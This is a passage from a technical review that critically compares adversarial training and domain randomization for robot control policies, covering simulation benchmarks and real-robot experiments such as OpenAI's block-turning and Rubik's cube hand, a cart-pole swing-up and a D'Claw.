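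All of these cells except the standard one are outside the training range, so the results bear on a question the proofs don't settle, which is whether training against an adversary helps with changes that the adversary can't reproduce. A push on the hopper's foot can't reproduce a heavier torso, yet the hoppers that trained against such pushes coped better when the torso mass changed. The pushes are more directly linked to friction. Pinto and colleagues plotted the adversary's forces and found that it pushed against gravity while the hopper's foot was on the ground, which reduces friction, and horizontally against the motion while the foot was in the air.

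"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) also froze each policy and trained a new adversary to disturb it. RARL's policies did better in this test too, which is less surprising because they had trained against similar adversaries.

None of these experiments compares RARL with another robust method. EPOpt, which trains on sampled masses and frictions, had appeared the year before, and Pinto and colleagues cite it. The RARL results show that training with an adversary can beat training at one fixed setting, but not that it beats domain randomization.

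### Tests of action-robust training

Tessler and colleagues tested their two action-robust methods on the same kind of robots. Both methods build on DDPG, an algorithm that trains a deterministic policy from stored experience, which was also the only baseline. They chose the settings on Hopper, considering five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2, four ratios of agent updates to adversary updates, and three exploration schemes. They trained five seeds for each setting and ran each final policy for 100 episodes, without an adversary, at masses not used in training.

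The probabilistic method, which sometimes replaces the agent's action, worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy method, which blends the two players' actions, was often competitive but showed no clear pattern in α, and small changes to its settings could change its performance radically. Tessler and colleagues settled on α = 0.1 for both methods and used it on other robots without retuning. Those robots give a fairer test than the Hopper, whose results are probably a little optimistic because its test masses influenced the choice of settings.

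In tests by Tessler and colleagues, both the probabilistic and the noisy method beat DDPG on most tasks when masses changed and when random actions sometimes replaced the policy's own. They also beat it with no disturbance, which suggests that part of the gain is unrelated to robustness. Exploration could be one source, since the probabilistic method beat the baseline on Hopper even without added exploration noise. To check this, the researchers let the agent act alone while it gathered data and used the adversary only in the learning updates. The noisy method kept most of its gain, but the probabilistic method needed the adversary during both data collection and learning.

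The probabilistic method did worse than DDPG on the inverted pendulum. Tessler and colleagues offer two explanations: they had tuned the settings on Hopper, and an adversary that is too strong can make it impossible to keep the pole up. Other adversarial methods have shown no advantage on the single pendulum either, including RARL, which only matched TRPO, and the cost-to-disturbance method in *Taming the Adversary*.

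Another result contradicts the theory. In the probabilistic game, it should not matter which player commits first, so training the adversary for many steps per agent step should give the same result as the reverse. On the simulated robot, however, giving the adversary more updates lowered performance. This may be because the agent received fewer updates in the same training time, and the stronger adversary may also have pushed training towards a poorer solution. The convergence proof for linear games requires the adversary to find its best reply after each small change to the agent, which can be a poor use of a fixed amount of training time.

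### Tests that include domain randomization

Later benchmarks use stronger adversarial methods. The best known is M2TD3 (Tanabe et al., 2022), which builds on TD3, a successor to DDPG. Its critic takes physical parameters such as mass and friction as an extra input. Its adversary picks the parameter values for which the critic predicts the lowest return, instead of pushing on the robot.

Two papers from 2024 compare M2TD3 with domain randomization and with newer methods. In *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, Zouitine and colleagues tested IWOCS, their search for one worst simulator after another, in eleven settings. Six of these varied friction and mass, and five added a third parameter. In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, Zouitine and colleagues tested adversaries that can change the parameters only slowly, on five robots with three uncertain parameters each. Both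 papers average over ten seeds and use the same score:

score = (return − TD3's return) / |M2TD3's return − TD3's return|

The table gives each method's average score over all settings in each paper. Ordinary TD3, trained at the nominal dynamics, scores 0, and M2TD3 scores 1 where it beats TD3 and −1 where it does worse. TC-M2TD3 is M2TD3 with a slow adversary. A dash means that the paper did not test the method.

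| Method | IWOCS paper, worst cell | IWOCS paper, average | Time-constrained paper, worst cell | Time-constrained paper, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, one setting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RARL | 0.00 | −1.71 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Domain randomization | 0.70 | 1.21 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IWOCS | 1.88 | 3.01 | – | – |
| TC-M2TD3 | – | – | 1.02 | 2.91 |

Domain randomization had a higher average than M2TD3 in eight of the eleven settings and on all five robots. In the worst cell, it scored lower than M2TD3 in nine of the eleven settings and on four of the five robots. This is what one would expect, since domain randomization optimizes the average and M2TD3 optimizes the worst case. Domain randomization sampled uniformly from the same set that the test grid covers, and M2TD3's adversary searched that set too, so every cell was inside the training range of both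 methods. The tests therefore did not involve the designer's hardest decision, which is how wide to make the ranges.

RARL did much worse here than in 2017. Its average return was below that of ordinary TD3 in nine of the eleven settings. The benchmark differs from the original in several ways, including the use of a learner other than TRPO and, in the time-constrained paper, an adversary that picks physical parameters instead of pushing on the robot's feet. These results count against this way of training an adversary, but they don't directly contradict the 2017 sweeps.

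IWOCS has the highest scores in its paper, though a few settings account for much of its lead. Its worst-cell scores average 1.88, but that includes 6.34 and 4.64 on Hopper, and the median is 1.12. It beat every rival's worst cell in six of the eleven settings, and a variant that searches for the worst simulator on a grid did so in seven. The comparison also changes several things at once. IWOCS trains its policies with SAC, while some rivals use other algorithms, such as TD3 for domain randomization. In states that none of its specialist policies has learned, IWOCS falls back on a policy trained with domain randomization, which may explain some of its high average.

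The search for the worst simulator did not always help. On a humanoid learning to stand up, the search found the same worst simulator in all ten runs, with a return of about 57,000. In six runs, further rounds raised the worst return to between 69,000 and 75,000. In the other four, the search found the same simulator again after one round of training, with the same low return, and stopped. IWOCS also did poorly on Ant, a four-legged robot. Zouitine and colleagues attribute this to Ant's wide parameter ranges, which include almost zero mass and friction, where the robot's movement becomes chaotic.

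The normalized scores can exaggerate differences. When the humanoid had two uncertain parameters, M2TD3 averaged less than ordinary TD3 and so scored −1, while IWOCS scored 5. This means IWOCS beat TD3 by five times the amount by which M2TD3 fell short, which is a small gain if M2TD3 fell only slightly short. Averaging such scores gives the most weight to settings where M2TD3 and TD3 performed similarly.

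### Slowly changing parameters

On average, the time-constrained paper's results support its argument that an unrestricted adversary makes policies too cautious. Slowing down M2TD3's adversary raised the average score from 1.00 to 2.91 and left the worst-cell score almost unchanged at 1.02. The worst-cell result varied by robot, however, rising to 1.49 on HalfCheetah but falling to −0.06 on Ant, slightly below ordinary training.

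Zouitine and colleagues also tested the policies against parameters that change during the episode. They froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it for five million steps, with the same limit on the rate of change as in training. TC-M2TD3 scored 2.90, domain randomization 1.47, M2TD3 1.00 and RARL −0.08. This test favored the time-constrained policies, which had trained against this kind of adversary. Domain randomization kept parameters constant within each training episode, but its policy still beat M2TD3. In a further test, the parameters changed at random by up to 0.1 per step, a hundred times the training limit, and the time-constrained policies again did best.

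Some of their policies received the true parameters as input. This extra information would never hurt a perfectly trained policy, but the version of TC-M2TD3 that received it had a worst-cell score of 0.39, against 1.02 for the version that didn't. Giving TC-M2TD3 the previous state and action, from which it might infer the parameters, raised its average score on three robots and lowered it on two. On the humanoid, the score fell from 3.28 to −1.38. Differences this large come from the training process, not from what the policies could achieve in principle.

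M2TD3 and domain randomization are also hard to tell apart on some tasks. If the published ± figures are standard deviations over the ten seeds, M2TD3's lead in the worst cell is clear on Ant (1.00 against 0.06) and likely on the walker (1.00 against 0.57). On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the differences are too small to distinguish from noise. On the humanoid, the two methods differ by about 1, but their standard deviations are 3.3 and 4.1.

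The two papers also provide a rough check on each other, because both tested domain randomization on four of the same robots with three uncertain parameters. Their worst-cell scores are similar on HalfCheetah (1.10 and 1.07), Hopper (0.73 and 0.86) and the walker (0.65 and 0.57), but on Ant one paper reports 0.61 and the other 0.06. The IWOCS paper took its results for competing methods from Tanabe and colleagues, while the time-constrained paper built its own baselines with a shared network design. The parameter ranges may also differ, so the comparison is not an exact replication.

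### Cells outside the training range

Kim and Sreenath explicitly distinguish test conditions inside the training range from those outside it. They varied the mass, inertia, friction and motor torque of a simulated walker one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the nominal value in steps of 0.1. Training covered scales from 0.8 to 1.2, so six of the eleven test values for each parameter were outside the training range. They compared their method, robust adversarial policy optimization (RAPO), with ordinary PPO, PPO with domain randomization, RARL and EPOpt, using five seeds. All five methods had the same number of simulated steps and networks of the same size, although RAPO needs more computation per step. Matching budgets is a weaker basis for comparison than tuning each method separately.

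Within the training range, RAPO performed about as well as ordinary PPO. Outside it, PPO's performance collapsed. Domain randomization slowed the decline but did not prevent it. RARL was unstable, and EPOpt was overly cautious. RAPO lost only a little return, even at the extreme scales. The quadrotor test described earlier had a similar outcome, with RAPO the only method that never crashed.

An ablation on the walker gives a fairer comparison with randomization than the main experiment does. Kim and Sreenath removed both of RAPO's components, the reweighting of simulators and the network that makes the value estimates more pessimistic. This left PPO trained on uniformly sampled simulators, which is domain randomization with the same settings as RAPO. Its performance dropped most steeply outside the training range. Restoring either component reduced the drop, and restoring both reduced it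 most.

The curves are flat for friction scales of 1.0 and above because the frictional force does not change, so the three friction cells above the training range test nothing new. Varying one parameter at a time also leaves out combinations such as a heavy walker with weak motors. Difficulty does not always increase with distance from the training range, so the edge of the grid is not necessarily the worst case. RAPO, for example, earned more at 0.5 times the nominal inertia than at 0.6 times.

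Kim and Sreenath also show heatmaps in which the predicted value rises across the whole range during training, and conclude that RAPO leaves no blind spots. The heatmaps show the critic's predictions after a single simulated step. The critic can be wrong about dynamics under which the policy would fail several seconds later, so the measured returns are better evidence.

### Robustness to forces and to parameters

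A policy that withstands an adversary's pushes may still fail when the robot's physical parameters change. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, tested both kinds of robustness on the same four tasks. Their method, RACER, trains the protagonist against a force adversary that receives less reward for attacking when the protagonist is already close to falling. It also penalizes large disagreements between the protagonist's two critics and between the adversary's two critics. They built it on QARL, which gradually makes the adversary more rational.

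In one test, they froze each final policy and trained a new adversary against it. In the other, they removed the adversary and averaged the policy's return over a grid of physical parameters, such as mass, friction and joint damping. The table gives the mean over five seeds. The grid results for RACER use the best weight they found for the critic penalty.

| Task | RARL, new adversary | QARL, new adversary | RACER, new adversary | QARL, parameter grid | RACER, parameter grid |
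|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 257.7 | 253.5 | 299.9 | 213.6 | 263.5 |
| Hopper, standing | 153.4 | 145.3 | 190.1 | 93.0 | 131.8 |
| Cheetah, running | 268.1 | 292.9 | 310.1 | 232.9 | 240.8 |
| Cart and pole, balancing | 497.8 | 498.3 | 498.5 | 295.1 | 301.5 |

On the cart and pole, the new adversary did almost no damage, and all three methods scored as much as an ordinary SAC policy that faced no adversary (498.5). When the physical parameters changed instead, QARL and RACER lost about 40 percent of that return. Wu and colleagues chose the adversary's maximum force and the width of the parameter grid, and a stronger adversary or a narrower grid would shrink this gap. Even so, the results show that a policy can resist one set of pushes almost perfectly and lose much of its return when the physics changes.

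RACER had the highest mean on every task in both tests, but its lead is often smaller than the uncertainty. On the hopper, it scored 37 points above RARL against the new adversary, but the standard deviations were 191 and 112 over five seeds per method, so the standard error of that difference is about 99 points. On the walker, the lead of 42 points has a standard error of about 31. Scores also depended on the weight of the critic penalty. On the walker's parameter grid, the best weight scored 264, one a tenth as large scored 239, and one ten times as large scored 205, which is below the 214 that QARL scored with no penalty. Choosing the best weight on the test grid tends to overstate the gain.

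Two comparisons are missing. Wu and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the SAC policy, reasoning that SAC has no adversarial agent, although Pinto and colleagues had done this for their ordinary baseline in 2017. Without that score, the table can't show how much adversarial training helps against an adversary. Wu and colleagues also trained all their policies at one setting of the physical parameters. A policy trained with those parameters randomized over the grid would have been the natural comparison in the second test.

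### What stays the same in every cell

A grid can cover only a few parameters. Testing ten values for each of three parameters requires 1,000 cells, and doing the same for ten parameters requires ten billion. The worst cell of a small grid is therefore the worst case over two or three parameters, with all others at their nominal values. An engineer who is also unsure of the motor strength, joint damping and centre of mass learns little from such a test about combinations of these parameters.

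The simulator's equations are also the same in every cell. Changing the mass or the friction coefficient changes a number in those equations, but the links stay rigid, and the contact model and motor delay stay the same. A policy could score well in all 1,000 cells and still fall over on a robot whose legs flex. Some simulators are more detailed than the standard walkers. Kim and Sreenath's quadrotor simulator includes sensor noise, propeller lag and the air that the propellers push down onto the load. A policy trained in that simulator has already trained with these effects, so testing it there doesn't show how it would handle an effect that the programmers left out.

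## Robot experiments with a comparison group

Running a policy on a physical robot tests it under effects that the simulator leaves out, such as flexing links and worn gears. One success doesn't show which part of the training caused it, so researchers have to train policies that differ in one respect and run them on the same robot at the same task. The opening example, in which two walking policies were run on the same slippery floor, is a small comparison of this kind. Such comparisons are scarce because hardware trials are slow and robots break.

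The results don't agree on how much randomization a robot needs. A robot hand trained without randomized dynamics failed to turn a block, while a cart trained without them balanced a pole. For a camera-guided, two-armed robot, randomizing the geometry of the scene helped more than randomizing its colours and lighting. A claw trained against an adversary withstood disturbances that stopped one trained without an adversary, but its designers did not try training on random disturbances.

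### Pushing a puck and turning a block

OpenAI's *Generalizing from simulation* describes an early experiment in which a robot pushes a hockey puck around a table. In simulation, the trainers varied the puck's friction and damping, the height of the table, the delay between actions and the noise in the observations. A feed-forward network, which has no memory of earlier observations, failed, but a recurrent long short-term memory (LSTM) network could use past observations to work out the dynamics and adjust. Peng and colleagues published this work in 2018, and Rizvi and Tomar credit them with popularizing randomized dynamics. Because the two networks differed in memory, comparing them doesn't show how much the randomization contributed.

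In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), researchers at OpenAI varied the randomization used in training. The robot, a five-fingered Shadow Dexterous Hand, holds a block and has to turn it to one target orientation after another. A trial ends when the hand drops the block, spends 80 seconds on one target or reaches 50 targets, and the score is the number of targets reached.

The researchers trained five policies, each in a different simulator. One simulator had observation noise, random physical parameters and added effects that the physics engine doesn't model. Three others each left out one of these, and the fifth left out all three. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand, where a motion-capture system tracked the block.

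| Left out of training | Median | Mean | Score in each trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 18.8 | 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4, 1 |
| Observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 45, 35, 23, 11, 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 1 |
| Random physical parameters | 2 | 3.5 | 7, 7, 7, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| Unmodelled effects | 2 | 3.5 | 16, 7, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1.1 | 6, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

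Ten trials are enough to tell some of these policies apart. If we pick one trial at random from the fully randomized policy and one from another policy, and count a tie as half a win, the fully randomized policy wins 94 percent of the time against the policy trained with no randomization, 85 percent against the one trained without unmodelled effects, and about 82 percent against the one trained without random physical parameters. Against the policy trained without observation noise, it wins 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

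The researchers think observation noise mattered little because motion capture is precise. They also tracked the block with cameras and a neural network, which is much noisier. With this tracking, leaving observation noise out of training lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5. However, with ten trials each, two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 8 percent of the time.

Leaving out either the random physical parameters or the unmodelled effects hurt performance nearly as much as leaving out everything. The hand failed within a few targets if either group was missing, so the two don't contribute separate shares of the success. Because each group combines several changes to the simulator, the experiment doesn't show which parameters the hand needed.

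The researchers interleaved the trials of the five policies, so that any change in the hand during testing would affect all of them. They trained only one policy per simulator, so the table doesn't measure the variation between training runs with the same settings. They report that training in simulation was very stable.

The hand needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn the task in the plain simulator and about 100 years to reach the same performance in the randomized one. On OpenAI's computers, training took 1.5 hours in the plain simulator and 50 hours in the randomized one.

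The fully randomized policy also did much worse on the real hand than in simulation, where its median was 50. The hand often dropped the block while tilting its wrist downwards. When the researchers locked that wrist joint and trained a policy for the locked hand, the median on the real robot rose from 13 to 28.5, although they ran these trials at a different time. Some failures happened because the edge of an object caught in a screw hole, which the simulator did not model. With an octagonal prism in place of the block, and some further training, the median was 30 in simulation and 5 on the robot. With a sphere, the hand achieved only a few rotations in a row. The researchers suggest this was because they had not randomized any parameter related to rolling, or because a rolling object is more sensitive to details such as the screw holes.

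### Memory on the real hand

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* also compares networks with memory (LSTM) and without it (feed-forward), all trained with every randomization. On the real hand, the LSTM policy had a median of 13. The feed-forward policy had a median of 3.5 when trained with an LSTM value network and 3 when trained with a feed-forward one. The feed-forward policies often got stuck and ran out of time.

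Without randomization, feed-forward and LSTM policies learned the simulated task equally fast and well. Memory therefore helped when the dynamics varied and the policy couldn't see them, as the theory of latent MDPs predicts. The researchers also looked for signs that the LSTM was identifying its simulator. After the network had handled a block for five seconds, they could predict from its internal state whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80 percent of cases.

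The hardware evidence for memory is weaker than the evidence for randomization. The researchers ran the three networks at different times and note that repairs often changed the hand in between. The ten LSTM trials also represent the fully randomized policy in the table above, so an unusually good or bad set would have distorted both comparisons.

### A cart that needed randomization for one task

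Xu and Tran trained two policies for their laboratory cart and pole, one to keep the pole upright and one to swing it up from hanging until the balancing policy can take over. They trained the balancing policy at a single setting, with a detailed model of their equipment, and it worked on the real cart. In five recorded runs, it recovered when someone tapped the pole as far as about 14 degrees from upright.

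Xu and Tran's first swing-up policy, also trained at a single setting, worked in simulation but broke one of the real cart's plastic wheels within two seconds. It had learned to change the motor voltage abruptly, for instance from 8.3 to −6.9 volts in 0.02 seconds, which made the wheel slip. They then added a filter that moves the motor voltage only a thirtieth of the way towards the policy's command in each 0.01-second step. With the filter, a command that flips from 10 to −10 volts changes the motor voltage by less than 0.7 volts in one step.

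With the filter in place, Xu and Tran trained seven more policies, some with a curriculum that gradually widened the random ranges. They tested each policy in 100 simulated episodes with noisy measurements and commands, and then on the real cart.

| Randomized in training | Curriculum | Pole reached upright in simulation with most noise | On the real cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (two runs) | No | 83 and 82 of 100 | Failed |
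| All physical parameters, ±10% | Yes | 88 of 100 | Failed |
| All physical parameters, ±10% | No | 0 of 100 | Failed |
| Four parameters, ±10% | Yes | 88 of 100 | Failed |
| Four parameters, ±10% | No | 0 of 100 | Failed |
| Three parameters, ±5% | Yes | 100 of 100 | Worked |

The three parameters in the successful run were the inertia of the motor's rotor and the two constants that relate the motor's current to its torque and its speed to its voltage. Xu and Tran chose them after a sensitivity analysis showed that they had low to moderate effects on the motion. The fourth parameter in the failed runs was friction at the pole's hinge. The successful policy, together with the balancing policy, usually got the pole upright and stable in 15 to 40 seconds. One of the failed policies swung the pole for 200 seconds without getting it near upright.

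These results suggest that a little randomization of well-chosen parameters works better than none or a lot. The experiment can't establish this, because the successful run differed from the four-parameter runs in the number of parameters, the width of the ranges and the length of the curriculum, and Xu and Tran did not train the three-parameter version without its curriculum. Only one of seven attempts succeeded, so luck in training could also explain part of the result. Xu and Tran describe their findings as evidence from a limited campaign.

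The policies' simulated scores show how hard it is to choose a policy before testing it on hardware. In the noise-free simulation, the successful policy had an average reward of −1,371, while four of the failed policies scored slightly higher, between −1,329 and −1,341. The policy with the highest average reward, about −915, never got the pole upright even in simulation. In the noisiest test, only the successful policy brought the pole up every time.

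### Accurate models and motor controllers

*Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (Díez and Aznar, 2026) describes another robot policy trained without randomization. Azzam and colleagues used measurements and a neural network to fit a dynamic model to a real drone, then trained a policy in that model to navigate and avoid collisions. The policy succeeded in 90 percent of the real-world experiments.

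Two features of the drone could explain why it didn't need what the hand needed. Azzam and colleagues had identified the drone's dynamics before training, so the simulator's errors were small. Their policy also chose velocities, which a separate controller turned into motor commands. If a drone is heavier than expected, such a controller can raise the thrust until the drone reaches the requested velocity, so the error in mass has little effect on the policy. Truong and colleagues went further and trained navigation policies in a simple simulator that doesn't model forces at all, leaving the rest to the robot's own controller. According to Díez and Aznar, Truong's group argues that a detailed physics simulator is slow and may cause the policy to overfit to the simulator's inaccuracies.

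The hardest part of the robot hand's task can't be delegated in this way. Whether the block turns or falls depends on the contact forces between the fingers and the block, which are difficult to measure and change as the fingers move.

The need for randomization can also vary between tasks on one robot, as it did with the cart. During balancing, the pole stays near upright and the cart moves slowly, so a model has to be accurate only in a small region. Swinging the pole up involves fast motions and large voltages, and the wheels may slip. Xu and Tran think that ignorance of the motor's physical limits, together with small modelling errors, caused the first swing-up policy to fail.

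A model of the actuator, meaning the motor and its electronics, can remove such errors. If a real motor takes 0.1 seconds to reach most of the commanded torque but the simulated motor responds at once, a policy trained in simulation will send its corrections too late. Varying the mass and friction in training doesn't teach the policy to account for this lag, but simulating the measured lag does. The hand experiment is consistent with this, since leaving out the added unmodelled effects hurt performance as much as leaving out the random physical parameters.

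On this account, the studies disagree because their simulators had different remaining errors. Rizvi and Tomar's simulated pendulum study is consistent with this, since a few measurements made randomization unnecessary there. A direct test would train four policies for the same robot, with and without an identified model, and each with and without randomization. However, Díez and Aznar point out that a policy trained on an identified model is sensitive to effects the model leaves out and to changes in the robot over time.

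### Random forces

Randomizing parameters requires a designer to choose a range for each one. A simpler method is to apply random forces to the simulated robot during training, which leaves the designer little more to choose than the size of the forces. Rizvi and Tomar report that Valassakis and colleagues found that, when the simulator couldn't reproduce the real system, this method was competitive with online adaptation, in which the policy adjusts to the robot's dynamics as it runs.

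Random forces imitate a wrong parameter poorly. In the earlier example, the real cart weighs 1.5 kg instead of 1 kg, so a steady 6-newton push falls short by the equivalent of 2 newtons at every step. If the trainer draws a random force between −2 and 2 newtons at each step, the forces average out to about 0.1 newtons in either direction over 100 steps, so the policy never has to overcome a lasting shortfall.

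Random forces can teach a policy to keep correcting, because no command has exactly the expected result. This helps against many small errors, including ones that nobody thought to put in the simulator, which may explain why the method did well where parameter ranges couldn't cover the real system. It also makes random forces a natural baseline for adversarial training, in which an adversary learns how to apply the same kind of disturbance.

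### Colours, lighting and table height

Domain randomization of images is a separate technique that has also been tested on real robots. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 10,000 real trials with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The researchers fine-tuned an existing model to imitate 100 simulated demonstrations of each of five tasks: ringing a bell, placing a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and picking up two bottles. They then ran the policies on a real robot with two arms and one camera, with no further training.

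Jin and colleagues randomized five features of the simulated scene, separately and together. Three affect appearance: background textures, lighting and irrelevant objects on the table (distractors). The other two are spatial: the table's height, varied by up to 3 cm either way, and the camera's position, varied by up to 1 cm. Each training condition had 260 real trials per task, or 520 for the cup. The table gives the average success rate over the five tasks.

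| Randomized once per episode | Real success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Distractors | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Jin and colleagues tested each policy in a plain scene and then changed one feature of the real scene at a time. Pooled over the five tasks, their trial counts show that training with random table height helped more than training with random lighting, whichever of these features changed, even when it was the lighting.

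| Change in the real scene | Trained with nothing randomized | Trained with that feature randomized | Trained with random table height |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | – | 42% |
| Table texture | 6% | 17% | 24% |
| Lighting | 8% | 17% | 32% |
| Distractors | 4% | 9% | 15% |

The policy trained without randomization failed in 88 percent of trials even in the plain scene, which had a white background, familiar objects and no distractors, so an unfamiliar appearance was probably not its main problem. A policy that has seen only one table height and one camera position can learn to move to roughly fixed places, then miss when the real table or camera is slightly out of position. If the table height varies during training, the policy has to find the object in the image. Jin and colleagues similarly suggest that spatial variation strengthens the link between what the camera shows and how the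 arm moves.

Randomization did not solve the hammer task when there were distractors on the table. The task had no successes in 600 trials across ten training conditions, including those that trained with distractors. The published numbers also contain an error. For three conditions that combine features, the detailed counts for the bell repeat those for the bottles. For one of these conditions, the detailed counts give a success rate of 21 percent, while the main results give 48 percent. The tables above don't depend on these counts.

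Jin and colleagues also compared drawing the random features once per episode with redrawing them for every frame. Redrawing raised the average success rate from 20.8 to 26.7 percent for camera position, from 15.4 to 21.0 percent for background and from 12.9 to 13.7 percent for lighting. This is consistent with the usual practice of drawing physical parameters once per episode, because a wall can change colour between frames without affecting the motion. Jin and colleagues kept the table height and distractors fixed within each episode to avoid disrupting the task.

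The experiments did not randomize masses or friction, but they included policies trained in one simulator with badly wrong physics, where gravity was about a two-hundredth of its real value and friction was close to zero. Policies trained with realistic physics did better on the robot, but realistic images helped more. The policy outputs target joint angles and leaves the forces to the arm's own controllers, which may explain why the physics mattered so little. Physics would probably matter more for a hand that has to balance a block on its fingertips.

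All of these policies learned by imitation. In a further experiment, Jin and colleagues continued the training with reinforcement learning in simulation. The average real-world success rate was 5.6 percent before this step, 33.4 percent after reinforcement learning without randomization, and 42.8 percent after reinforcement learning with it. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, and randomization added about 9 percentage points.

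### A claw trained against an adversary

In Jian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation*, the robot is a D'Claw, a claw that has to turn a three-armed object by more than 180 degrees within 40 time steps. The adversary adds its own action to the motor commands:

executed command = protagonist's command + α × adversary's command

Both commands lie between −1 and 1 for each joint. At α = 0.6, an adversary can turn a command of 0.5 into −0.1, reversing the joint's direction. Jian and colleagues alternately trained the two players in simulation, for 20,000 episodes each. They chose α = 0.6 after many experiments because it gave the most robust protagonist. Their baseline was a policy trained with the same algorithm, SAC, for the same number of episodes but without disturbances.

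Both policies ran on the real claw, 50 times in each condition. In some conditions the disturbance was random noise, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiplied by α. In others it came from the trained adversary.

| Size of disturbance (α) | Random noise: adversarially trained | Random noise: baseline | Adversary: adversarially trained | Adversary: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
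| 0.5 | 98% | 88% | 86% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 82% | 4% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 92% | 38% | 2% | 0% |

Adversarial training made a large difference in two conditions. At α = 0.5, the adversary stopped the baseline almost every time, while the adversarially trained policy succeeded in 43 of 50 runs. Under random noise at full strength, the adversarially trained policy succeeded in 46 runs and the baseline in 19. At the two lower noise levels, the gap was only five or six runs out of 50, which could be chance. Both policies always succeeded without a disturbance, so the task was too easy to show whether adversarial training worsened performance under normal conditions.

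The protection against the adversary did not extend far beyond the strength used in training. The success rate fell from 86 percent at α = 0.5 to 4 percent at α = 0.8. The protection against random noise lasted up to α = 1.0. Random noise pushes a joint one way and then the other, while the adversary can push against the task at every step.

The adversary in this test had trained against the protagonist, not the baseline, so it wasn't tailored to the baseline's weaknesses. Jian and colleagues did not report training a new adversary against the finished protagonist, which Pinto and colleagues did in simulation. Such an adversary might have exposed new weaknesses. Jian and colleagues also did not change the object's load or friction. The results therefore show robustness to faulty motor commands, but not how the policy would handle an object that is harder to turn.

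The experiment lacks a policy trained on random noise. Jian and colleagues used random noise only to test their policies, and they tuned α only for the adversarial method. They trained their baseline without any disturbance, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a learned adversary from that of training with any disturbance. A third policy, trained with random noise whose strength was tuned just as carefully, might have matched the protagonist in the noise tests. The adversary would then have added only protection against deliberate attacks at α = 0.5, which differ from the errors of a worn motor because those aren't chosen to make the claw fail.

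## Robot demonstrations and systems in use

The best-known results from randomized simulators are demonstrations, such as a robot hand that manipulates a Rubik's cube, a four-legged robot that walks through snow and a drone that beats champion pilots. Most lack a comparison group, so they resemble medical case reports. Such a demonstration shows that transfer from simulation to reality is possible for one robot and one task. Its failure count gives a rough idea of reliability in the conditions tested, but not in others.

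Credit is also hard to assign, because the engineers combined randomization with other techniques:

- A terrain curriculum makes the simulated ground harder as the policy improves.
- A privileged teacher is a policy that sees facts available only in simulation, such as the exact shape of the ground. A student policy, which gets only the robot's own sensor readings, then learns to imitate it.
- A learned actuator model is a neural network that imitates the real motors and their controllers.
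- A real-data correction adjusts the simulator until it reproduces recorded motion.

| System | Randomized in simulation | Other techniques | Real data used before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's cube hand, 2019 | Physics, delays, sensor noise, images, disturbances | Ranges that widen automatically, memory | Joint recordings to calibrate the simulated hand |
| ANYmal quadruped, 2020 | Physical parameters, terrain | Privileged teacher, terrain curriculum, memory | Learned model of the joint controllers |
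| A1 quadruped, 2021 | Friction, load, motor strength, terrain | Module that estimates the dynamics from recent motion | None |
| Swift racing drone, 2023 | Errors in the estimated position | Training on the race track itself | Recorded flights to correct the simulator |
| SimVLA household robot, 2026 | Cameras, kitchens, objects, robot, lighting | Planned demonstrations, visual questions, the policy's own attempts | Motion recordings to calibrate the simulated robot |

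### The Rubik's cube hand

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) works with the same model of five-fingered hand that OpenAI had used to turn a block. An ordinary solver program works out the moves, and the policy must carry them out with the fingers, either by flipping the cube to bring a new face to the top or by rotating the top face a quarter turn.

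The researchers trained the policy entirely in simulation and used automatic domain randomization to widen the ranges of simulated conditions. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s², the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams and its width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres. The researchers also varied friction, joint damping, tendon stiffness and motor strength, and added delays, slack in the motors and sensor noise. A separate network, trained on images with random lighting, materials and camera angles, estimated the cube's position from camera images.

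"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" added an adversary to training so that the policy would cope with effects the simulator leaves out. At every step, the simulator blended the adversary's action with the policy's, as in the noisy action-robust MDP, and pushed and twisted each small block of the cube. The researchers also tried random disturbances and adversaries trained to make the policy fail. To their surprise, the policies that transferred best to other simulators had trained against an untrained network whose random weights were redrawn for each episode. Because such a network responds to the same situation in the same way throughout an episode, it can imitate a lasting fault, which independent random forces can't. It also doesn't have to be trained in alternation with the policy.

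Each policy had ten trials on the real hand. The researchers started from a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as hard as solving it and easier to set up. All trials used the same sequence of 26 quarter turns, which required 43 steps including the flips. A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube, spent 128 seconds on one step or completed 50 steps.

| Policy | How the system read the cube's faces | Average steps completed | At least half the sequence | Whole sequence |
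|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
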